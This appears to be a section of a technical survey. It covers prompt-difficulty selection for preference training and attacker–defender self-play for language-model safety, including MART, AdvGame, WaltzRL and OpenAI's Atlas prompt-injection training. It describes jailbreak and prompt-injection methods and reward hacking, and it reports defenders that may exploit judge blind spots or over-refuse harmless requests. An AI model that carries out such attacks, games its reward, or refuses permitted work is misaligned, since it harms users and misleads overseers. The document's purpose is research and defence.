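Challenger–solver methods for mathematics and programming need no learned judge, because a majority vote among the responder's answers or a set of unit tests, as in the work of Chen and colleagues, decides what counts as correct. Yu and colleagues made a larger comparison with fixed data, testing R-Zero against General-Reasoner, a model trained on 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web. On an average of nine mathematics and reasoning tests, R-Zero scored 48.2 against General-Reasoner's 54.3 with Qwen3-4B-Base, and 53.7 against 56.0 with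 Qwen3-8B-Base. Yu and colleagues then gave the generator a few human examples to imitate and mixed human questions into the responder's training, using 5% of the same collection, or about 11,600 examples. R-Zero's scores rose to 50.7 and 56.7, which closed the gap for the larger model but not for the smaller one.

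## Fixed prompt pools sorted by difficulty

Language Self-Play and J-Zero reward the prompt generator when the responder scores badly, and eva tells its rewriting model to make prompts harder. Researchers can test whether hard prompts make good training material without building a generator, by sorting a fixed pool of prompts by difficulty and training the same model on different parts of it. The two groups that did this most directly in 2025 found that the hard prompts were the least useful.

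### The hardest quarter of UltraFeedback

In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao and colleagues measure a prompt's difficulty by having the model write ten answers to it and averaging the reward model's scores. A lower average means a harder prompt. This average estimates $V(x)$, so sorting prompts from hardest to easiest ranks them by their estimated zero-sum reward, $-V(x)$. The experiment therefore shows what a model learns from the prompts that a zero-sum generator would pick from an existing pool.

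They sorted the roughly 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts by difficulty and set aside the hardest quarter. For comparison, they drew three random samples of the same size from the other three quarters. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a preference pair for DPO training. The scores below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Lengths are averages for the answers on that test, presumably in characters. Figures for the easier prompts are averages over the three samples.

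| Model | Score before training | After hardest quarter | After easier prompts | Length before | Length after hardest quarter | Length after easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.10 | 24.23 | 29.53 | 1,115 | 1,502 | 2,112 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.63 | 25.96 | 28.62 | 1,594 | 1,718 | 2,031 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.75 | 34.31 | 34.76 | 1,972 | 2,059 | 2,221 |

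Hard prompts improved every model, but they helped Tulu and Mistral less than easier prompts did. Tulu scored between 28.15% and 30.83% when trained on the three easier samples, and the lowest of these scores was almost four points above its score when trained on the hard quarter. When Xiao and colleagues trained a separate model on each quarter of the pool, the score rose steadily from the hardest quarter to the easiest. Tulu and Mistral also scored slightly better when trained without the hardest quarter than when trained on the full pool.

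For Llama the difference is only 0.45 points, which they attribute to its greater capacity. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT have the same number of parameters and come from the same base model. They differ in their later training, as Tulu had only supervised fine-tuning, while Meta had already put Llama through preference training.

Answer length is another possible explanation. Tulu wrote the shortest answers before training and benefited most from easy prompts, Mistral came second on both counts, and Llama, whose answers were already long, hardly benefited. This is what we would expect if easy prompts mainly teach a model to write the fuller answers that a GPT-4 judge prefers, although three models are too few to establish it. The length correction should remove much of this effect, and for Tulu it cuts the difference between easy and hard prompts from 13.3 points to 5.3. It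 may not remove all of the effect, because when Dubois and colleagues told one model to be brief or detailed, its corrected score still changed by almost ten points.

### Attempts to make hard prompts useful

Xiao and colleagues also tested ways to make the hard prompts more useful for training Tulu, which scored 34.37% after training on the full pool in random order. Presenting the prompts from easiest to hardest gave 33.78%. They then looked for better preferred answers to the hardest prompts. Picking the best of 20 samples instead of five gave 33.64% and 33.17% in two versions of the experiment. Taking the preferred answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model, gave 34.41% in one version and 26.08% in the other.

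They conclude that the problem is the model's limited capacity, not the quality of the preferred answers. The experiments don't quite establish this. If Tulu can answer a hard prompt well only once in a hundred attempts, 20 samples will include a good answer about 18% of the time, so for most such prompts the preferred answer would be as poor as before. The 70B model's answers are better, but they also differ from Tulu's in style, so DPO can reduce its loss by learning to tell which model wrote which answer, without learning what makes one answer better. In the run that scored 26.08%, Tulu's answers grew to an average length of 2,659, which suggests that it learned the larger model's style rather than what makes its answers better.

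### The easiest 30%

The change that worked was keeping only the easiest 30% of the prompts. Xiao and colleagues compared this subset with the full pool and with a random 30%.

| Model and test | Full pool | Random 30% | Easiest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | 34.37 | 33.48 | 38.89 |
| Tulu, Arena-Hard | 38.8 | 34.1 | 40.1 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | 29.24 | 27.88 | 31.43 |
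| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 21.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The 4.5-point gain for Tulu on AlpacaEval 2 is probably too high, because the 30% cut-off was chosen as the best of several between 10% and 50% on the same 805 questions used to report the gain. If five cut-offs were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 1.7 points, the best would score about two points above the average by luck. The real bias is smaller because the runs share test questions, and so some of their chance error. On Arena-Hard, the easiest 30% beat the full pool by only 1.3 and 1.9 points, which is within the noise. Its 6.0-point lead over a random 30% there for Tulu is more convincing.

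Runs with two other reward models are better evidence, since they seem to have reused the 30% cut-off without retuning it. The corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 36.39% to 39.45% with ArmoRM-8B and from 37.59% to 40.09% with the other reward model, so a gain of about three points over the full pool looks more realistic. Length doesn't explain these gains, either. With ArmoRM, the easy-prompt model wrote shorter answers than the full-pool model (2,032 against 2,313), and with the other reward model the lengths were nearly equal.

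A more basic problem with the difficulty score is that a reward model trained on comparisons under the Bradley–Terry rule learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding three points to every answer to one prompt would leave all the model's predicted preferences unchanged but make that prompt look easier. Average scores for different prompts are therefore comparable only to the extent that the network happens to make them so.

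In practice they seem to be fairly comparable. The rankings from Skywork-Reward, the main reward model in the study, and ArmoRM, which had different training data and a different loss, have a correlation of 0.72. About 9,400 prompts are in the hardest quarter of both, or some 60% of the quarter. Xiao and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's own difficulty ratings, sorted into four equal groups, matched the quarters in more than 85% of cases. This is surprisingly high, given how much the two reward models disagree. (They also cite a statistical test as evidence that ten samples per prompt are enough, but they read it backwards. A p-value below 0.05 in that test means that the scores from ten and from twenty samples have different distributions.)

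Agreement between reward models can't rule out a shared bias. If both give lower scores to answers in maths or less common languages, the hardest quarter will fill up with those prompts, and pruning it will remove them from training. Xiao and colleagues don't break the quarters down by topic or report a maths test, so any harm from such pruning wouldn't show up in their results.

### Mean reward and the reward gap

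These findings don't necessarily contradict eva, which trained a good responder on prompts that a model had made harder, because eva selects prompts by the gap between the best and worst sampled scores rather than by a low average.

In the theory's four-prompt example, sorting by average score puts the mastered prompt A first, while sorting by the gap puts the learnable prompt B first. Both methods discard C and D, on which the responder never writes a good answer. If the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback contains many such prompts, its poor results are what we would expect from eva's signal. The study by Xiao and colleagues is therefore much stronger evidence against the zero-sum reward than against the gap.

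An easiest-30% rule would keep A, but eva would never draw it, because it offers nothing to learn from. Xiao and colleagues don't report the gaps within each quarter, so it is unclear whether the easy prompts worked because their scores were high or because the answers to them also varied.

The base models also differ. Ye and colleagues started with Gemma, which scored 47.11% on the corrected AlpacaEval test, and Xiao and colleagues started with Tulu, which scored 18.10%. Hard prompts did no measurable harm even to Llama, which started at 23.75%, so there is little reason to expect them to harm Gemma.

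Sorting a pool can only remove prompts, whereas eva also writes new ones, and its gain was roughly twice as large with rewriting as without. Eva rewrites prompts on which the responder's answers already varied, so the new prompts are more likely to be within the responder's ability than hard prompts from UltraFeedback, which were written without this responder in mind.

In one of eva's ablations, rewriting prompts with high average scores beat rewriting those with low averages by 1.8 points on Arena-Hard, which is consistent with the study by Xiao and colleagues. That difference is too small to mean much, and the two runs scored almost the same on the corrected AlpacaEval test, at 55.01% and 55.04%.

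### Difficult preference pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to preference pairs in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They split a dataset in half at random, train a model on each half with DPO, and measure each model's loss on the pairs in the other half. They do this for three random splits and use each pair's average loss as its difficulty. A high loss means that a model trained on thousands of other pairs still doesn't favour the answer the dataset marks as better.

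The same pairs seem to be hard for different models. Gao and colleagues trained 40 models, of four types and on different subsets of the data, and found that they learned 300 test pairs in much the same order. Training on only the easier 50% or 60% of pairs improved all four types of model on both datasets. A shuffled order worked about as well as an easy-to-hard one, so the benefit came from leaving the hard pairs out. This agrees with the failed ordering experiment on Tulu.

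The abstract reports gains of 9 to 16 points in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, not corrected for length. After length correction, the gain over DPO is 12.0 points for Mistral-7B (15.1% to 27.1%) and 6.7 for Llama-3-8B (18.2% to 24.9%). These gains are still large, but Gao and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper, while they chose the learning rate for their own method from five values. They also admit that their method favours longer answers.

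Their experiment on model size is the best evidence that difficulty depends on the model being trained. With Qwen-2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and ten runs for each, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% to 71% to 81%. A cut-off chosen for a small model would therefore discard harder pairs that a larger model could learn from. Both groups suggest choosing the cut-off by the trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2.

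Pruning also has a drawback that AlpacaEval doesn't measure. On GSM8K, a school maths test, Mistral scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.48% after training on the easier half of the pairs. Gao and colleagues found that maths problems are common among the difficult pairs, and that the pruned model often gave correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs brought the score back to 28.58%. The other three models also scored lower with pruning than with DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points. A responder could lose the same skills if an adaptive generator avoids whatever it finds difficult.

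Some of the hard pairs are just mislabelled. In one of the hardest, the task is to decide whether the sentence "You need to pay for world cup tickets" follows from a given text. The answer marked as better is a gushing paragraph about passports, and the rejected one is "Yes." Gao and colleagues argue that mislabelling isn't the main cause, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs did not help. But if a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing them all would correct that quarter and spoil the other three quarters. The test therefore shows that most of the labels are right, but not that the wrong ones are harmless.

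Using the same loss function, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues that difficult pairs, where the model being trained barely prefers the right answer, are the better training data. The DPO loss gives little weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so pairs with a narrow margin give a much stronger signal. The argument assumes that the margin isn't negative. A mislabelled pair can have a margin of −4 and a weight of 0.98, which makes it one of the strongest signals in the dataset and a harmful one. The loss alone doesn't show whether a large update moves the model in the right direction.

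### Selecting by disagreement and uncertainty

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) select prompts by how much the answers differ in quality. For each prompt, they sample five answers, use the reward model to compute the probability that each beats each of the others, and take the variance of those probabilities. The variance is close to zero when every comparison is even and reaches 0.25 when every comparison is one-sided.

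This measure is less sensitive to a single odd score than eva's gap. Suppose the answers to one prompt score 8, 8, 8, 8 and 1, perhaps because the reward model misjudged the last one, and the answers to another score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The gap is larger for the first prompt, 7 against 6, but the preference variance is larger for the second, about 0.17 against 0.10, because nearly all its answers differ.

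Guo and colleagues trained on the half of each pool with the highest variance and compared it with a random half, for two models and two pools. Training on the high-variance half gave higher scores in all four comparisons on both benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.4 points on the corrected AlpacaEval test and by 1.2 to 2.4 on Arena-Hard. Each difference is small, but their consistency suggests a real effect of a point or two. Xiao and colleagues used a closely matching setup, also training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with the same reward model. In that setup, selecting prompts by variance made a difference of 1.3 points, while selecting by difficulty made almost none.

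They also compared their measure, preference variance, with choosing the half of the prompts that had the widest reward gaps, which is essentially eva's signal without the rewriting. Preference variance did better in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points after length correction. The wide-gap half beat the lowest-variance half in only four of the six. The experiment didn't include a random half, so it doesn't show whether choosing by reward gap is better than choosing prompts at random, but it adds to the doubt about how much eva's signal contributes.

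The paper claims that training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance produced a better model than training on the whole dataset, with a corrected score of 34.3% against 32.5%. The difference is about one standard error, and the paper doesn't include a control trained on a random 10% of prompts, which might also have done well.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about difficulty from Xiao and colleagues. In its experiments, adding five million new prompts did not improve the model. About 90% of the new prompts already scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the higher the scores, the more the responder learned to raise them without improving its answers, a problem known as reward hacking. The researchers therefore kept the prompts that scored low compared with others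 in the same domain, such as maths or creative writing.

Two differences may explain the conflict. Ranking within a domain avoids treating a whole subject as hard, and the training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an online method that can exploit a reward model for much longer than one pass of DPO can. If reward hacking is worse on easy prompts, some of the gain from the easiest 30% could also come from hacking that GPT-4 judges do not detect. The smaller gains on Arena-Hard are consistent with this, but no experiment has tested it.

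Active learning is the general problem of choosing which examples to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) surveys versions for preference training, several of which adapt D-optimal design, a statistical method that picks the measurements expected to narrow down a model's parameters most. One version for DPO has a worst-case guarantee on the estimation error. Such guarantees cover how accurately a model learns the preferences, not whether its answers improve, which is what a developer cares about.

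*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of whether active selection beats random selection. Its active method picks the prompts on which the responder's answers are least predictable, then the pairs of answers that the responder itself implies differ most in quality. The comparison method picks pairs at random. Both methods used the same prompt pool, number of labels and amount of optimisation. The experiments covered models of up to seven billion parameters and several judges, from a small classifier to GPT-5. Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

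The one benefit of active selection was stability. With Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.55 points with one judge and 12.35 with another, with standard deviations around 15 points because some runs collapsed and others did not. Active selection kept accuracy almost unchanged with both judges. The abstract says that active selection failed to reduce such collapses, which doesn't match these results. With the small classifier as judge, some models reached win rates above 90% while losing more than ten points of general accuracy, so a win rate alone can hide serious damage. Oh and colleagues tested one selection method, which chose among existing prompts. Their result gives reason to doubt that a clever signal works better than random selection, but it doesn't show whether generating new prompts would.

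### What a fair comparison must hold equal

These experiments also show that comparisons between adaptive and fixed prompts can easily mislead. Both methods should train on the same number of prompts for the same number of rounds, as in eva's offline comparison of evolved prompts with new human prompts. The comparison should also allow pruning of the fixed pool. Sorting alone improved Tulu's score by about three points, so an adaptive method that beats an unsorted pool by three points may do no better than a filter.

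Reward-model calls are easy to overlook. An offline round of eva scores six answers to each of 10,000 prompts to estimate the gaps, then scores answers to the new training set, for a total of about 120,000 calls. A second round on new human prompts needs only 60,000, so with the same number of calls, the fixed pool could have twice as many answers per prompt. Pruning also requires extra calls. Xiao and colleagues point out that the easiest 30% requires much less training, but ranking the pool takes ten scored answers per prompt, or about 610,000 calls, twice as many as ordinary training on the full pool.

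Comparisons of compute should include everything used to choose the data. Gao and colleagues train six extra models on half the dataset each before the final run on the selected half, for a total of 3.5 passes over the data, compared with one for DPO. A generator also uses compute to write the prompts. If a larger model writes them, the comparison should either count that compute or use prompts from the same model in the fixed pool.

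Equal tuning means trying the same number of settings for the fixed and adaptive runs and choosing among them on questions excluded from the final score. A cut-off chosen on AlpacaEval 2 needs to be confirmed on a different test. The fixed runs need as much care as the adaptive ones because a poorly tuned baseline produces an apparent gain, just as an over-tuned method does.

Finally, both sides of the comparison need several seeds. The three easier samples for Tulu had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. With that much variation, it would take about seven or eight runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points. Ye and colleagues ran one of each, and most of the differences they report between evolved and human prompts are about two points or less.

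## Safety training with separate attacker and defender models

In the safety version of the game, the prompt generator is an attacker that tries to draw out harmful answers, and the responder is a defender that learns to answer safely. Impossible prompts are less of a problem here than in general instruction following. Researchers trained a separate model for each role before they tried using one model for both.

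### Frozen targets and alternating rounds

Early work trained only the attacker. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test prompts for another, the target. They generated the prompts by instructing the attacker, by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning. The target stayed frozen, so the method found failures without fixing them. A developer could train the target on the prompts it failed, but the retrained model would fail in different places, so the attacker would be out of date.

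Developers mostly relied on people to find new attacks. Meta had more than 350 people attack its Llama 2-Chat models, producing 14 batches of prompts over several months. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to automate both attack and defense with two models that take turns. Both start as a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, and the attacker also learns to imitate about 1,700 adversarial prompts written by people.

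In each round, the attacker writes variations on the prompts that worked in the last round, and the defender answers them. One reward model scores the answers for safety and another for helpfulness. The attacker then trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the defender trains on the answers that scored well on both measures, which usually excludes bare refusals. Both models learn by supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning.

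The table shows the share of answers that the safety reward model counted as violations.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, like the seed prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Human-written, from Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Written by the current attacker | not reported | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

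The attacker kept pace for two rounds and then fell behind. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because too few successful attacks remained to train on. They suggest that further progress would need outside help, such as human attackers.

Their abstract reports that the violation rate fell by 84.7%, as measured by the same reward model that chose the training data. Human annotators found that it fell by a little over half, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model counted more violations than people did before training and fewer afterwards, so the defender may have learned to exploit its errors. But the reward model also found only about half as many violations as people did in answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were not trained against it, so it may simply miss some of the harm in answers from well-trained models.

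The closest thing to a control is an attacker that writes new prompts from examples and never learns. It drew the fewest violations and improved the defender least. However, unlike the other attacker, it was not trained on the seed prompts before the game, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of learning during the game. No run repeats safety training on just the 1,700 human prompts.

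*DuoGuard* (2025) applies the two-player idea to a guardrail, a small classifier that screens a chatbot's traffic. Its defender learns to label text as safe or unsafe rather than to answer it.

### Alternating reinforcement learning against a safety classifier

Zheng and colleagues train both the attacker and the defender with PPO. Their convergence theorem covers an idealised form of this game. They argue that supervised fine-tuning, which MART uses, makes it hard to balance the two sides, but they didn't test MART.

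Both players are Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues first train the attacker to rewrite harmful prompts, using about 20,000 examples. They made these examples by having Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro rewrite prompts that people had used to attack Anthropic's models. During the game, the attacker rewrites existing harmful prompts.

The defender trains first, on the attacker's prompts. Its reward is the probability that its answer is safe, as estimated by a safety classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard. The defender then stays fixed while the attacker trains to lower that probability and to earn the diversity reward. Both players train with their KL penalties, and the cycle repeats.

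The main baseline, ordinary RLHF, trains the defender with PPO on a fixed set of prompts, for the same total number of steps. The figures are attack success rates.

| Defender's training | Anthropic attack prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Salad-Bench jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 23.4% |
| PPO on fixed prompts | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% | 16.7% |
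| PPO with a learning attacker | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% | 15.4% |
| The same, with the diversity reward | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% | 10.4% |

Making the attacker adaptive helps very little without the diversity reward. The gain over fixed prompts is about three prompts out of 700 on BeaverTails and about eight out of 360 on ToxicChat. With the diversity reward, the attack success rate is 37% to 58% lower than with fixed prompts, a difference too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test prompts.

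The Salad-Bench result is the most useful for judging whether the defender learned anything general. Salad-Bench's prompts are jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's safety training. Zheng and colleagues split them by attack method, so the defender faced kinds of attack that were absent from the attacker's initial training.

Since most of the gain comes from the diversity reward, the experiments should have included PPO on a fixed set of prompts as varied as the attacker's. The "paraphrase" baseline, which uses the initial attacker to reword the prompts, is probably not even a partial substitute. Its defender scores 31.7% on the Anthropic prompts, slightly worse than with no safety training, while PPO on the original prompts reaches 10.9%. Rewording is unlikely to undo all the benefit of PPO, so this baseline probably had a different kind of training.

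The tests also use Llama Guard as the judge, so if the training reward came from the same classifier, the defender may have learned to exploit some of its blind spots. The reward has no term for usefulness, and the experiments don't test usefulness or over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from extra refusals.

The evidence that training against an adaptive opponent helps is stronger for attackers than for defenders. Zheng and colleagues tested their attackers on two public chat models and on their own defender trained on fixed prompts. When attackers trained with the diversity reward rewrote the Anthropic prompts, the one trained against a frozen model succeeded 33.6% of the time, and the one trained against a defender that was also learning succeeded 48.6% of the time. The second attacker also led by 17 and 9 points on the other two datasets. They suggest that the frozen model was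 too easy a target to teach the attacker much.

### Why AdvGame is not zero-sum

Researchers at Meta developed AdvGame, which first appeared in December 2025. In the published version, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a zero-sum reward gives the attacker the wrong goal.

The game starts from a seed, a plain request labeled harmful or harmless in the dataset. The attacker rewrites it, and the defender sees only the rewrite. The defender should comply if the seed is harmless and deflect if it is harmful. Deflecting means engaging with the user and offering safe, related information. The judge rates how well the defender deflects from 0 to 10. Unreadable text and full answers to the harmful request get 0 to 2, flat refusals get 3 to 5, and good deflections get 8 to 10.

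In a zero-sum game, the attacker would earn as much by making the defender produce gibberish as by getting it to give real help with something harmful. Paulus and colleagues expect the attacker to take the easier route, which would teach the defender little about safety. AdvGame instead reverses the defender's standards for the attacker, rewarding it when the defender complies on harmful seeds or deflects on harmless ones. Gibberish is neither compliance nor deflection, so both players lose when the defender produces it. To win, the attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse.

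As in Self-RedTeam, the harmless seeds make blanket refusal costly, which it isn't under Zheng and colleagues' reward.

Paulus and colleagues state that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium. They find the best answer to each rewrite separately, without considering how the attacker behaves. This would work if the defender knew which seed each rewrite came from, but the defender doesn't know. An ambiguous prompt could come from a harmful seed or a harmless one. If three-quarters of its appearances come from harmful seeds, the defender should usually deflect, and if only a quarter do, it should usually comply. The best answer therefore depends on how the attacker behaves. An equilibrium may still exist, but their argument doesn't prove that it is unique. Separately checking that each rewrite keeps the seed's intent makes such prompts rarer but can't remove them all.

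### How AdvGame updates both models

The attacker produces two rewrites of each seed, and a judge checks whether each one is faithful to the seed. The defender writes two answers to each faithful rewrite. The judge picks the better answer, and the two answers become a preference pair for the defender.

The judge then compares the winning answers to the two rewrites by the attacker's standard. For a harmful seed, it prefers the rewrite whose answer complies more. If only one rewrite is faithful, that one wins automatically, and if neither is, the seed is skipped. The two rewrites become a preference pair for the attacker. Because the comparison uses the defender's better answers, the attacker trains against an opponent slightly stronger than the current defender.

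Both models then take a training step in the same iteration, using the DPO loss in the main version. In MART and the method of Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, one model has to finish a round before the other can train.

Paulus and colleagues prefer comparisons because they expect a language model to be better at choosing between two answers than at scoring one reliably. In their published example prompt, the judge still scores both answers, so the practical difference is that it sees them side by side.

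To keep training stable, the training text comes from moving averages of the two models' weights rather than the newest versions. The printed update rule gives 95% of the weight to the newest model, which would make the average almost pointless. The 95% presumably belongs to the old average, so the average would trail the newest model by about 20 steps. A run lasts at most 1,000 steps or 48 hours on 16 high-end GPUs, half of them generating text and half training.

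### Safety gains and their cost in usefulness

Paulus and colleagues trained two defenders, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama refused to write attacks, so the attacker in that run was a version of it with refusals removed. GPT-4o judged the safety tests, while other models served as judges in training, so any weaknesses in the training judges that the defenders learned to exploit would be less likely to help them in the tests.

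| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, HarmBench | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 6.4% |
| Attack success, WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 2.1% |
| Attack success, DAN | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 69.9% |
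| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 82.4% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 88.0% |
| Arena-Hard score | 55.5 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 score | 29.9 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 32.8 |

The safety gains are large on most tests. The exception is Llama on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online, where the rate fell by only about seven points. The attacker may never have written prompts of that kind, in which case the defender would not have trained on them.

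Llama also stopped answering about 30% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which are written to look like jailbreaks. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance across both models as slight, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. They attribute the loss to the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to write enough of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts the defender needed. They suggest adding ready-made prompts of this kind to the training data, but didn't try it.

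The rise in Arena-Hard scores probably has little to do with attacks. On harmless seeds, the defender receives ordinary preference training for helpfulness, which Arena-Hard measures. In a variant where the attacker didn't learn to attack, Qwen scored 61.8, about the same as in the full game.

A model can easily become safer by refusing too many requests, as other defences show. Paulus and colleagues ran the same tests on *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025), a method that alternates between training an attacker and a defender and retrains the defender from scratch in each of two rounds. Attacks on its defender succeeded only 0.1% of the time on WildJailbreak, but the defender answered only 11.2% of the harmless requests there and scored 4.4 on Arena-Hard. A Llama version of AdvGame that trained on scores with GRPO also had a low attack success rate on WildJailbreak, 1.5%,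 but answered fewer than half of the harmless requests.

Two defences that involve no game did about as well as AdvGame against the HarmBench and WildJailbreak attacks and far better against DAN, where attacks on their models succeeded at most 1% of the time. AdvGame's model scored much higher on Arena-Hard, at 41.0 compared with 22.1 and 20.7. The other two models started from Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1, which may explain some of the difference.

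### What training the attacker adds

Paulus and colleagues tested the method on Qwen, removing parts one at a time. In the "fixed attacker" run, the attacker learned only to write in the required format and received no reward for successful attacks.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
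| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Answers scored one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |

The fixed attacker produced nearly all of the safety gain on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Training the attacker roughly halved the remaining attack success on WildJailbreak, from 16.6% to 8.5%, which matters in practice. But on all three safety tests, weight averaging and the way the judge compares answers each made a bigger difference than training the attacker did. Each result is a single figure with no error bar.

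The fixed attacker still generates new rewrites throughout training, so using it is not the same as training on a fixed prompt set. WildJailbreak includes ready-made adversarial prompts, harmful and harmless, and Paulus and colleagues used a few hundred of them for validation. Training the same defender on the ready-made prompts, with the same judge and averaging, would show whether a developer needs an attacker model.

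Tests of the trained AdvGame models also included attacks that adapt to the target. Against Qwen, two methods that use a language model to revise readable prompts succeeded 45.0% and 48.8% of the time before training, and 7.2% and 10.0% after. A third method uses the model's weights to search for strings of characters that need not make sense. Its success rate fell less, from 61.6% to 25.3%, but AdvGame's attacker writes only natural language, so the defender never trains on such strings.

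Developers could use AdvGame's attacker on its own to test other models. With ten tries per request, it succeeded against the original Qwen model 55.6% of the time, more often than either method that revises readable prompts, without searching during the attack.

### A partner that gives feedback

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also trains two models together, but as partners. Its method, WaltzRL, uses prompts from fixed datasets of jailbreaks and of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. A conversation model answers each prompt, and a feedback model writes advice for a second attempt if it judges the answer unsafe or needlessly cautious. The conversation model earns 1 for an answer that is safe and doesn't over-refuse, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's main reward is the change in that score after its advice, so it gains nothing from commenting on an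 answer that was already good. Both models stay in use after training.

WaltzRL isn't asymmetric self-play in the usual sense, because neither player writes prompts. It is relevant here because its baseline is close to the comparison missing from AdvGame. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B alone on the same fixed prompts, with the same reward for the conversation model:

| Version | Average attack success | Average over-refusal |
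|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Trained alone on fixed prompts | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| WaltzRL, feedback model only trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL, both models trained | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Training on fixed prompts, without an attacker, cut unsafe answers by more than half and over-refusal by two-thirds. This suggests that a good supply of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts accounts for much of the reduction in over-refusal. The feedback model then removes most of the remaining unsafe answers, but it requires running a second model. It intervened on only 6.7% of ordinary AlpacaEval prompts.

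These numbers aren't enough to determine whether WaltzRL or AdvGame makes a safer model. Before training with either method, Llama-3.1-8B has an attack success rate on WildJailbreak of 39.0% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 58.6% in Paulus and colleagues' tests. This 19.6-point difference is larger than many of the gains in this field.

### Attack-and-train loops in products

All of these experiments used research models, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters. Public accounts of the same loop in products are much less detailed. In December 2025, OpenAI described such a loop for its Atlas browser agent in the post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user.

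OpenAI trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning to find such injections. The attacker can test an attack on a simulation of the agent, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the attack before committing to it. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that work, and it had already released one to Atlas users. This broadly follows MART's method of alternately training an attacker and a defender, but the defender here acts on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions.

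The post is good evidence that a large developer considers the loop worth running, but it gives very little evidence of how well the loop works. OpenAI gives an example of an attack that the updated agent catches, but it doesn't report attack success rates before and after the update, a comparison with training on a fixed collection of known injections, or figures for attacks on real users. OpenAI's attacker can also read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders normally can't, so the attacks it finds may differ from the ones criminals use. OpenAI doesn't expect anyone to solve prompt injection completely.

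## Safety training with one model in both roles

MART, AdvGame and the method of Zheng and colleagues all train two models, one to attack and one to defend. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* introduces Self-RedTeam, which trains a single model to attack itself and resist those attacks. Its safety theorem applies only at an equilibrium that training may never reach, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

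### A round of Self-RedTeam

Each round starts with a seed, a plain request from the WildJailbreak dataset. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful, and half are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, one harmless seed asks for a program that reads public government files, and its harmful counterpart asks for one that deletes government files.

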